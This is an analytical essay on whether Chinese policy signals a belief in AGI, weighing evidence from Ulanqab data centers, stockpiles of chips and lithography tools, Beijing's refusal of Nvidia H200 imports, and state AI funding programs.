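Analysts told Olcott and Wu that they saw little risk of overbuilding, because Chinese companies' use of AI was growing so fast. Edison Lee of the investment bank Jefferies said the question was whether the new centers could get enough chips, given American and Chinese restrictions on buying Nvidia chips and the limited output of Chinese factories. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*, a Hungarian summary of Olcott and Wu's article, adds that the cost of renting chips was rising, but it gives no prices,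 so it is unclear how much of the earlier fall has been reversed. Old centers may still have unused space despite the shortage, because a developer who needs 10,000 linked chips can't use a center with 200.

Companies have good commercial reasons to choose Ulanqab. Data centers there pay about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity, compared with 0.80 in Beijing. A one-gigawatt center running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would save nearly 4 billion yuan annually. The cool climate cuts the cost further, and a signal takes only about four milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. Ulanqab has the cheap power that attracted builders to the far west, with much less signal delay.

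The new centers are also far bigger. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that small early clusters stayed near the coast, while clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have moved inland. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one campus already has as much computing power as 123,000 H100s, and projects that it will have the equivalent of 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Huawei has a site in the same region with the equivalent of about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

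These estimates undermine the 2025 argument on all three points in the table. ChinaTalk's skeptic said that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. A campus of roughly that size now exists, although its owner may divide it among many jobs instead of training one model. Epoch AI thinks the chips are Huawei's, which would mean that Chinese chips are no longer too weak for anyone to want in large numbers. It also thinks ByteDance may own and use them. If so, a private company has made the kind of investment that the skeptic said no investor would make. The centers built in 2023 and 2024 were a poor guide to what China's largest companies would do once they had enough chips and a reason to use them.

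The data centers in Ulanqab don't prove that China's leaders now believe in AGI, either. ByteDance runs some of the country's most popular apps and could fill a very large campus with their users' requests. DeepSeek and Z.ai are building centers of at least a gigawatt in the region, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Bloomberg report. Their founders talk about AGI, but they don't speak for the Politburo. Beijing mostly regulates what the companies build. It now requires central approval before work starts on large projects, and it requires operators in the national hubs to keep their centers sufficiently busy. When Xi visited Ulanqab's data-center zone on 16 October 2026, he called for better coordination of computing, electricity and water, according to CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*.

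Officials' electricity forecasts may be more informative than the visit. Xataka reports that the head of China's National Energy Administration expects data centers to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, almost five times the 2025 figure. The research firm BloombergNEF expects only 329 billion. The two forecasts may count different facilities, but the official one suggests that at least one part of the government is preparing for very rapid growth in computing. It may expect AGI, or it may only expect hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots and AI agents every day.

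## Chinese stockpiling of AI chips and lithography tools

While many of China's local data centers were half empty, its largest technology companies were buying as many Nvidia chips as they could get. Factories in China were also buying record amounts of chipmaking equipment. Much of this buying came shortly before the United States tightened its export controls. A company that expected AI to transform the world would rush to buy in those conditions, but so would any company that might soon lose its supplier.

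### What Chinese companies bought

| Period | Buyers | Purchases | Reported amount | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 to September 2020 | Huawei | Server processors, programmable chips, base-station chips | 18 to 24 months' supply of key American parts | Cutoffs of May and September 2020 |
| 2023 | Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba | Nvidia A800s and other AI processors | $5 billion in orders | October 2023 |
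| 2024 | Huawei, Baidu, start-ups | High-bandwidth memory | 13 million stacks | December 2024 |
| Early 2025 | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | Nvidia H20s | At least $16 billion in orders | April 2025 |
| Until TSMC halted supply | Huawei, through intermediaries | Dies for Ascend AI chips | 2 to 2.9 million | Already illegal |

Huawei bought its first big stockpile mainly for telecom networks and cloud services. It began stockpiling in late 2018, just after Canada arrested its chief financial officer, and Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?* quotes a source who said the company was "preparing stocks for wartime". When Washington blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, the head of its chip unit told staff that the reserve had been "Plan B" and was now part of "Plan A", according to Yicai Global. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020)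 lists Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips as the main items. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, shipped Huawei over two million chips for 5G base stations before the September 2020 cutoff, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). The reserves kept the network business supplied, but sanctions badly hurt Huawei's phone business, according to Barrett's *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off* (2021).

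In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for that year. JW Insights reported that they had also bought $4 billion of processors for 2024 and that they feared new controls. Washington restricted the A800 two months later. Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation in Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, saying that such companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centers and often order many months ahead.

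Chinese firms began stockpiling high-bandwidth memory in early 2024. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024), in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, reported that China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. Most buyers wanted a version two generations behind the best, according to Asia Times. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to The Decoder, that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, more than half the total, in the month between when the American rule was announced and when it took effect.

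The H20 buyers also had plenty of warning. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing for a ban in 2024 and wanted a million chips. Qianer Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies placed $16 billion in orders in the first three months of 2025. Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA’s H20* puts the total at more than $12 billion over a longer period, and says the ban came before the companies had the year's supply they wanted.

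The Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside Huawei's Ascend chips, don't really belong with purchases made ahead of a control. American rules already barred TSMC from making them for Huawei, which got them through shell companies. Huawei was therefore rushing to get them before it was discovered, rather than before a new rule took effect.

### How analysts detect a stockpile

A stockpile is whatever a company has bought and not yet used:

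stock now = earlier stock + purchases − chips used or sold

Outsiders seldom have every figure they need to calculate a stockpile. Customs records can show purchases, but usually only for a whole country. In early 2019 the Council on Foreign Relations noticed that China's imports of manufactured goods in 2018 had been strong compared with its exports, and asked whether Huawei's stockpiling of chips could be the reason. This was plausible because one analyst put Huawei's normal share of world chip demand at 8 to 9 percent. But estimates of the stockpile ranged from three months' supply to a year's, and the trade figures couldn't show which was right.

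Suppliers' accounts are often more precise. Listed companies usually report sales by region, and a sudden rise in sales to China just before a rule takes effect suggests stockpiling. Reported losses can also indicate how many orders went undelivered. After the H20 ban, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, missed $2.5 billion of sales in one quarter and expected to miss another $8 billion in the next, according to Fortune (2025). Much of the reported $16 billion in orders therefore probably never reached China, and an analyst who treated the orders as a stockpile would have badly overestimated its size.

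Buyers' balance sheets give an incomplete record of stockpiling. Huawei has disclosed that it spent over $23 billion on essential components (Mayersen, *Huawei has spent billions on a two-year stockpile of American chips*), but ByteDance is unlisted and doesn't publish full accounts. Accountants also count a chip as inventory only until its owner installs it in a data center, when it becomes equipment. A company can therefore buy two years' worth of processors, install them all and report almost no inventory.

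Analysts can also estimate a stockpile by comparing purchases with production. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the newer 910C. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so Huawei needed roughly 2 million dies for the two years. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei received more than 2.9 million from TSMC, which would leave at least 900,000 in reserve. But government officials told the think tank CSIS that Huawei received over 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. If the true figure was close to 2 million, less than a third below SemiAnalysis's estimate, Huawei had almost no dies left except those that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had produced for it.

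Taking a chip apart sometimes gives the best evidence of who made it. The research firm TechInsights examined Huawei's Ascend 910B and concluded that TSMC, not SMIC, had made it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a very similar chip. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

### Why fear of a cutoff is enough

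Suppose a company will need a chip in a year. The chip costs 100 now and would cost 200 after a cutoff. If the company buys it now and stores it, the chip loses 30 in value over the year as better ones come out.

Buying now costs 130, counting the lost value. If q is the chance of a cutoff, waiting costs on average

100(1 − q) + 200q = 100 + 100q

Buying early is cheaper than waiting when 100 + 100q is greater than 130, which means when q, the chance of a cutoff, exceeds 30 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on AGI, and it would be the same if the company wanted the chip to recommend products to shoppers.

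By early 2025, after more than two years of tightening controls, 30 percent would have been a low estimate of the chance of an H20 ban. Companies that could use the chips immediately had even more reason to buy, because they lost less by buying early.

Belief in AGI could still affect the decision by raising a company's estimate of what it would cost to be without chips. A company that thought AGI was near might put that cost at 400 instead of 200. Waiting would then cost 100 + 300q on average, and buying early would be cheaper once the chance of a cutoff passed 10 percent. So the believer and the skeptic would behave differently only if they thought the chance of a cutoff was between 10 and 30 percent. Once newspapers are reporting that a ban is likely, both will buy. A stockpile would be stronger evidence of belief in AGI if the buyer had started it when hardly anyone expected controls,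 but the buyers of the memory and the H20s had clear warnings.

Huawei's stockpile of 2018–2020 is a useful check on this argument, because the company hoarded on this scale for reasons that had little to do with AI. The stockpile reportedly cost over $23 billion, more than the value of the H20 orders, and most of the parts were for base stations and ordinary servers.

### Chipmaking tools

Fear of a cutoff is an even stronger reason to buy tools early, because a lithography machine can work for decades and loses value slowly. If it lost only 10 in a year and the other numbers stayed the same, buying early would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a cutoff exceeded 10 percent. After a cutoff, a replacement might also be unavailable at any price.

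SEMI, the equipment makers' industry association, put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at about $28 billion in 2022 and $37 billion in 2023. SEAJ (2026), its Japanese counterpart, gives $49.6 billion for 2024 and $49.3 billion for 2025. These totals include spending by foreign-owned factories in China. The rise is consistent with a rush to buy before further controls. The Decoder notes that Japan and the Netherlands were slow to match American rules, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up.

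If companies had only been stockpiling, however, their purchases should have dropped once they had enough. SEMI forecast a fall in 2025, but spending fell by only half a percent. SEAJ reported spending of $11 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 7 percent more than a year earlier. Either companies feared new controls for years, or Chinese factories were using most of what they bought.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines, also reports how much of its business comes from China. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* puts China's share of ASML's machine sales at 47 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 42 percent a year later. The share was only 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Edge Singapore, so a single quarter's figure is not a reliable guide. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter,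 vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts the share at 23 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

ASML's sales to China probably fell much less than China's share did, because other customers bought more. ASML's total revenue rose 55 percent over the year, and if its machine sales grew at the same rate, its sales to China fell by only about 15 percent. The drop in share is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a buying spree is ending, although ASML had predicted a significant fall in Chinese sales for 2026.

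ASML's finance chief dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, according to Parameter. A year later, in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026), he attributed China's purchases to "intrinsic demand" for mainstream logic and memory chips, as well as new factories. ASML wants permission to keep selling to China, so it has an interest in making these purchases sound routine, but the industry totals mostly support him.

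### Training chips and advanced tools

If AGI were the main reason for the buying, purchases should be concentrated in the hardware that frontier training needs. The chip purchases only partly fit this. The A800 was a training chip, and its buyers were developing their own large language models. The H20 is better suited to inference, and Liu describes the orders as being for running AI. But the H20 was the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell in China, so a buyer who wanted to train a frontier model would have ordered it too. The H20 orders are therefore weak evidence of what the buyers would have preferred.

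The tools were mostly for making older kinds of chip. Chipmakers use mature processes for the cheap chips in cars and washing machines, and advanced processes for AI processors. In 2023 SEMI's president attributed China's strong demand to "mature-node technologies", according to Circuits Assembly, and SEMI (2026) says Chinese chipmakers spent their 2025 budgets on mature processes "and select advanced capacity". Manufacturers of cars and washing machines need many chips whether or not AGI arrives, so most of this spending isn't evidence of a belief that AGI is coming.

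Some machines can make both less advanced and fairly advanced chips, which makes the division less clear. One is the Twinscan NXT:1980Di, a deep ultraviolet machine that ASML could still sell to China in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. China's lack of extreme ultraviolet imports isn't informative either, because ASML can't export those machines there.

Orders for Chinese-made tools may be a better guide, since Washington can't simply ban their sale. In late November 2026, analysts from the investment bank Nomura visited six Chinese toolmakers. UDN's *陸半導體設備廠訂單爆滿 2029年可能再擴產* reports that orders had generally grown by more than 50 percent in 2026. Naura, one of the six, expected about 40 billion yuan of orders, with 40 percent from memory makers, 40 percent from advanced logic and 20 percent from mature processes. Nomura expects the memory maker CXMT to mass-produce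 its own high-bandwidth memory from 2027.

Chinese factories are therefore buying more of the equipment that AI needs than the earlier import figures suggest. This is partly a response to the controls, because a factory that can't import an advanced tool has to buy a Chinese one. Memory makers are the largest buyers overall, and they also sell to makers of phones and ordinary servers. But the share of advanced logic is hard to explain unless chipmakers expect strong demand for AI chips or high-end phones.

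### Whether the quantities point to AGI

The cutoff calculation explains why a company would buy early but not how much it would buy, because a company buying a year's supply must first decide how many chips it will need that year. On this view, stockpiling this much shows that Chinese companies expected enormous demand for AI, whatever they feared Washington would do. The $5 billion of orders reported in 2023 covered deliveries into 2024. Less than two years later, companies ordered more than three times as much in three months.

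This is a good argument about AI demand. Orders may exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more. But the increase is too large to dismiss, and the companies were risking their own money, so they evidently expected to need far more computing power than they had in 2023.

The chip orders are weak evidence of beliefs about AGI. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* attributes the surge in H20 orders to demand for DeepSeek's cheap models, which companies wanted to offer their customers immediately. Chips also lose value too quickly to be a good way to prepare for a distant event. A chip that loses 30 percent of its value each year is worth about a sixth of its original price after five years, so someone who expected AGI in 2035 would gain little by storing H20s in 2025. At most, the orders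 show what companies expected over the next year or two.

The known stockpiles also don't seem larger than commercial demand could absorb. SemiAnalysis expected China's 13 million memory stacks to run out by the end of 2025. The H20 buyers wanted a year's supply and got less. A five-year stockpile of training chips, far more than a company's customers could use, would be harder to explain without a belief in AGI, but none of these purchases was nearly that large.

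### Private buyers and the state

The chip buyers were mostly private companies acting for themselves. There is no sign that the government bought the A800s or H20s centrally, or distributed them to a few laboratories. Huawei has closer ties to the state, but it stockpiled dies and memory to make chips for sale. State-backed chipmakers have a larger role in buying tools, but self-reliance in semiconductors was policy long before ChatGPT.

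SMIC is the most revealing case. It is partly state-owned and one of the few Chinese companies able to make AI processors, yet SemiAnalysis found that it gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend chips because phone processors were more profitable. A government that thought AGI was near and decisive would have had a strong reason to tell SMIC to prioritize AI chips. SemiAnalysis warns that the allocation could change quickly. If Beijing ordered SMIC to give up phone profits to make AI chips, that would be better evidence of belief in AGI than any of the stockpiles.

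The Chinese government cares about the supply of AI hardware. The Decoder reports that Chinese negotiators pressed Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, not those on lithography tools or TSMC. That memory is used mainly in AI chips, so the request suggests that the government wants more of them soon, though it would also want them for ordinary AI services. The government has also stopped companies from buying AI chips. Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies to cancel their orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

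## Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

China's largest technology companies wanted more Nvidia chips than Washington would let them buy, and in July 2025 Beijing began limiting their purchases too. Its instruction to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D was one of several such steps. Unlike the stockpiling, these limits were clearly the state's choice, because officials stopped companies from buying chips they wanted.

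### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia announced in mid-July 2025 that it would resume H20 sales to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors, hidden functions that might let someone track a chip or switch it off from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In August Bloomberg reported that officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese leaders had also been offended when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

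In October the *Financial Times* reported that customs officers at major ports had begun checking shipments for Nvidia chips. In November, according to Reuters, officials told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. If a project was less than 30 percent complete, its builders had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a national data-center plan officials were drafting in June 2026 would require 80 percent homegrown technology, which would leave some room for foreign chips.

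Donald Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better training chip than the H20. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs had told shipping agents the H200 couldn't enter. Early in 2026 Beijing nevertheless authorized 400,000 of them for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, and considered making buyers purchase a quota of Chinese chips with every order. The companies didn't immediately place orders. By March Nvidia had enough Chinese orders to restart production, but the chips still didn't arrive. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) connects their failure to arrive with a speech in late April by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that Chinese AI needed independent innovation to "withstand any containment or suppression".

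On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Washington had by then licensed more buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

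Beijing had just begun to relax its limits. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s if they applied, stating how many they wanted and why. The total might be less than 200,000. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

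By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, but Beijing still hadn't approved bulk imports. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

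Since 19 November, American rules have also limited the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that in early December the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Tencent alone had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia hardware in 2027, despite more than a year of discouragement from Beijing.

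### The argument from refused imports

Chan argued in his newsletter on 15 February 2026 that a government sprinting toward AGI would have moved quickly to let in as many H200s as possible. Beijing had instead tried to balance importing some chips with supporting its own chipmakers, which he took as a sign that China was not in a race.

The evidence was weaker when he wrote. Beijing had already authorized the 400,000 chips, while a State Department security review was holding up the American licenses. No H200s were arriving that month, but an observer couldn't have been sure which government was responsible. This was much clearer by autumn, when Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, companies had placed orders and chips were waiting at the border. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had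 largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

The number of chips Beijing turned away is less clear. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 on the mainland, or about $37,500 per chip. Depending on how much of that price was for other parts, $2.4 billion would buy between 60,000 and 100,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the two sources may have been wrong.

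If the figure of 600,000 is right, the refusal meant forgoing a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centers at the end of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that the institute also put remote access at 24 percent of China's AI computing. Together, these estimates imply a total equivalent to about 4.2 million H100s. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and more memory, so the chips in Hong Kong would have added about 14 percent to that total, and a larger share to the computing suitable for training. Buyers clearly wanted H200s, since by the end of October an H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

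However, Beijing did not cut its companies off from Nvidia. They rented Nvidia's best chips abroad, and smuggled ones made up another 22 percent of China's AI computing by the same institute's estimate. 80,000 Hours says that Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. If the leadership knew about these other sources, it gave up less by refusing the H200 than the pile in Hong Kong suggests. When Washington moved against overseas rentals in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chinese ministries object to nearly every American control, but this objection is at least consistent with a government that wanted the computing power and disliked relying on imports for it.

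### What each motive predicts

Several motives could lead a government to refuse foreign chips, and they predict different exemptions for leading AI laboratories.

| Motive | Exemptions it predicts | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Expects decisive AGI soon | Quick and large, mostly for the best laboratories | Poor |
| Expects AGI later and wants secure supply first | Small, for training, with Chinese chips doing the rest | Good |
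| Wants a chip industry, whatever it thinks of AGI | Small, for companies that can show they need them | Good |
| Fears hidden functions | None for sensitive users, few for laboratories with valuable secrets | Mixed |
| Wants a better deal from Washington | Ones that come and go with the negotiations | Unclear |
| Doubts that more chips lead to AGI | Few for training | Poor |

Beijing granted its exemptions for training and wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, according to CNA. This division makes sense for a country short of good chips, because Nvidia's hardware and software have the biggest advantage in training. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports analysts' view that Beijing aimed to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. A government that expects AGI in the 2030s would adopt this policy, but so would one that only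 wants to keep Alibaba's chatbot competitive until Huawei can replace Nvidia.

The amounts and the recipients are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. Ten thousand H200s have less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest campus in Ulanqab, and a government that was racing would have put its few imported chips in one place instead of giving similar batches to several internet companies. The first reported deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, although DeepSeek, whose founder openly aims for AGI, could also apply. By late November, DeepSeek was among the buyers waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

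Security concerns explain Beijing's ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers better than they explain its limits on private companies. The fear of hidden functions was probably sincere. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location, and one condition for selling the H200 was third-party testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A suspicious official might see the testing as a chance to tamper with the chips. But Beijing approved the H200 for training models at China's most advanced laboratories, where it would have had reason to keep Nvidia hardware out if hidden functions were its main worry. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of another Nvidia graphics card in 2026.

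The bargaining explanation is harder to test. Beijing could have refused the H200 to show that Washington had offered too little, hoping to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. CNA reports that Trump said in November that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years. But Beijing relaxed its limits in July, between summits, and the Chinese readout of the November summit didn't mention chips. If refusing was a tactic, it had not worked by then, and Washington's next major step was to tighten its rules.

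Beijing may also believe that chips don't lead to AGI. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised this possibility in *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, soon after Trump approved the H200. If so, the refusal would be consistent with any timeline, because a government that expects AGI from some other method has no reason to rush for processors. But officials who thought extra computing power did little for AI research would be unlikely to have made an exception for training.

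### Timing and importance

Funding Chinese chipmakers fits every motive in the table, so it barely helps distinguish between them. Refusing scarce foreign chips is more informative because it slows China's own laboratories, which a government would be very reluctant to do if it thought the next two years would determine the course of the century. Moonshot AI warned in November that losing the computing it rents abroad could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

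A simple calculation shows what the refusal reveals. Let r be the chance that the race for AGI will be over before Chinese chips are good enough to compete in it. If it is, imported chips would have been worth A to the government. If it isn't, protecting the domestic industry is worth D. Refusing imports is the better choice when

(1 − r)D > rA

which means when r is less than D/(A + D). If A is 300 and D is 100, a government that refuses must think r is below 25 percent.

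If the government thought AGI was ten times as important, A would become 3,000 and D would become 1,000, but the threshold would still be 25 percent. We can therefore infer from the refusal an upper limit on how likely Beijing thinks an early finish is, but almost nothing about how much it thinks AGI matters. In practice the threshold would fall somewhat, because part of D is the ordinary value of having a chip industry, which doesn't grow with the importance of AGI. Budgets have the opposite weakness, because a government may spend heavily on a prize it considers enormous, however unlikely or distant.

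The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of D. SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity in November, which suggests that D was small. Chinese chipmakers could already sell nearly everything they could make, so letting in H200s would have taken few sales from them in 2026. If D was only 30, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, and the refusal becomes stronger evidence that Beijing didn't expect a quick finish. But officials may have been thinking beyond 2026. Engineers who write software for Nvidia chips are slow to switch, and investors are more willing to pay for new factories if they trust the government to keep a market open for them.

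Domestic chips could take a long time to replace Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, a very aggressive assumption, their combined computing power would be about 2 percent of Nvidia's. China doesn't need to match Nvidia to compete, but a government that accepts such a gap for the sake of self-reliance probably doesn't expect the race to be over by 2028. A Chinese scholar who advises the government on AI told The Straits Times that he would rather see the American curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". He was making the best of restrictions Washington had imposed, but someone who talks this way expects China to have years to develop.

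Chan's argument is therefore evidence against a sprint, and he claimed little more than that. It doesn't show that Beijing thinks AGI is far-fetched or unimportant. The stock in Hong Kong may be another test. Chinese companies are now losing the rented computing that made refusing the chips tolerable, so A has risen. If Beijing still keeps the chips out, it must be very confident that it has time. If it lets them in, it may only be replacing what its companies have lost abroad, and an analyst should check whether the chips go to one laboratory or many.

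## Chinese state funding for AI: AGI, industrial policy or stimulus

While Beijing was turning away Nvidia chips, it was promising enormous sums for Chinese chips and for data centers to house them. Newspapers usually describe this money as spending on an AI race, but it could also be industrial policy, meant to make China more self-reliant and productive, or stimulus, meant to replace some of the investment lost when the property market collapsed.

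### The main programs

| Program | Amount | Period | Source of money | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third semiconductor "Big Fund" | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | 15 years from May 2024 | Finance ministry, state investors, six large state banks | Stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | From January 2025 | The Big Fund and a state-backed manager | Stakes in AI companies |
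| Bank of China's AI plan | 1 trillion yuan | Five years from January 2025 | The bank's own lending, investment and insurance | Chips, data centers, models, robots, new materials and more |
| National venture guidance fund | 100 billion yuan of central money, with a hoped-for total near 1 trillion | 20 years from December 2025 | Special treasury bonds, then local governments and private investors | Small stakes in young technology companies |
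| Data-center plan (draft) | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years | Mainly government bonds and state funds | A national network of data centers |

The Big Fund is the government's investment vehicle for semiconductors. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and 204 billion in its second in 2019, so it was growing quickly before ChatGPT existed. In the third round, the state banks promised about a third of the capital and gave themselves up to ten years to pay it in. Leaders who expected AGI by 2030 would probably have wanted the money sooner.

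In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan in further chip subsidies. Arcesati expects the government to give priority to advanced manufacturing processes, which both AI processors and phone processors need.

The guidance fund's investments are too small to support frontier AI. It can't put more than 50 million yuan into any single investment, which would buy about 64 H200s at the prices on China's unofficial market in autumn 2026. That might help start a robotics company, but it wouldn't pay for a frontier training run. The national AI fund could make larger investments. State-led funds have already invested in Zhipu (now Z.ai), which aims for AGI. But ChinaTalk judged their investments of March 2025 to be of the same order as Zhipu's earlier funding, such as $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent.

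Adding up the table would count some money twice, because the Big Fund invested in the national AI fund and the Bank of China invested in the Big Fund.

### Where the $295 billion comes from

The largest figure, $295 billion, is also the least official. In *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 9 June that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was drafting the plan with other agencies. Its unnamed sources said state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers. Most of the money would come from government debt, including special bonds that typically run for more than ten years. Bloomberg said the discussions were at an early stage and that neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry responded to its questions.

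Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objects that officials had announced the figure in January 2025. The total was the same, but it covered different spending. Fan (2025), in *National data infra design underway*, reports that Shen Zhulin of the National Data Administration expected direct investment in data infrastructure of about 400 billion yuan a year, or 2 trillion over five years. His forecast covered investment from all sources and included networks and security facilities. The guidelines he was presenting were mostly about making China's data easier to find and use, and CSET describes their goal as a single catalog of public, corporate and personal data by 2029. Bloomberg's sources were describing data centers, with the state paying for most of them. Planners may have reused the old total for a new program, or the match may be a coincidence, since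 officials like round numbers.

The nearest thing to official confirmation came on 31 July, when the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, cited an outside estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030 (Liu Yuanyuan, *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, 2026). Jiang added that companies would supply most of the investment, according to Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026). Those companies could include state telecom firms, so his statement doesn't show how much of the investment would be private. The government has therefore confirmed that it wants a national computing network and expects trillions of yuan to go into it, but not that it will spend 2 trillion yuan itself.

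Bloomberg's sources also gave a total of at least $735 billion, including the power grid. That is about 5 trillion yuan, as much as the government already planned to spend on the grid alone, so it would be misleading to treat it as an AI budget.

### What each motive predicts

All three motives predict a lot of spending, so the totals don't help much in telling them apart, but the details should. In this table, the AGI motive means leaders expect decisive AGI within about five years.

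| | AGI | Industrial policy | Stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | A few frontier laboratories and their suppliers | Chipmakers, machine builders, companies adopting AI | Construction firms, equipment makers, local projects |
| Concentration | A few very large clusters | Spread along the supply chain | Spread across provinces |
| Timing | Speeds up after AI breakthroughs | Follows five-year plans and export controls | Speeds up when growth is weak |
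| Tolerance of loss | Very high, for a chance at the prize | High for products that replace imports, lower elsewhere | High, if the spending happens quickly |
| Location | Wherever a huge site can get power fastest | Near existing industry and national hubs | Wherever investment and jobs are short |

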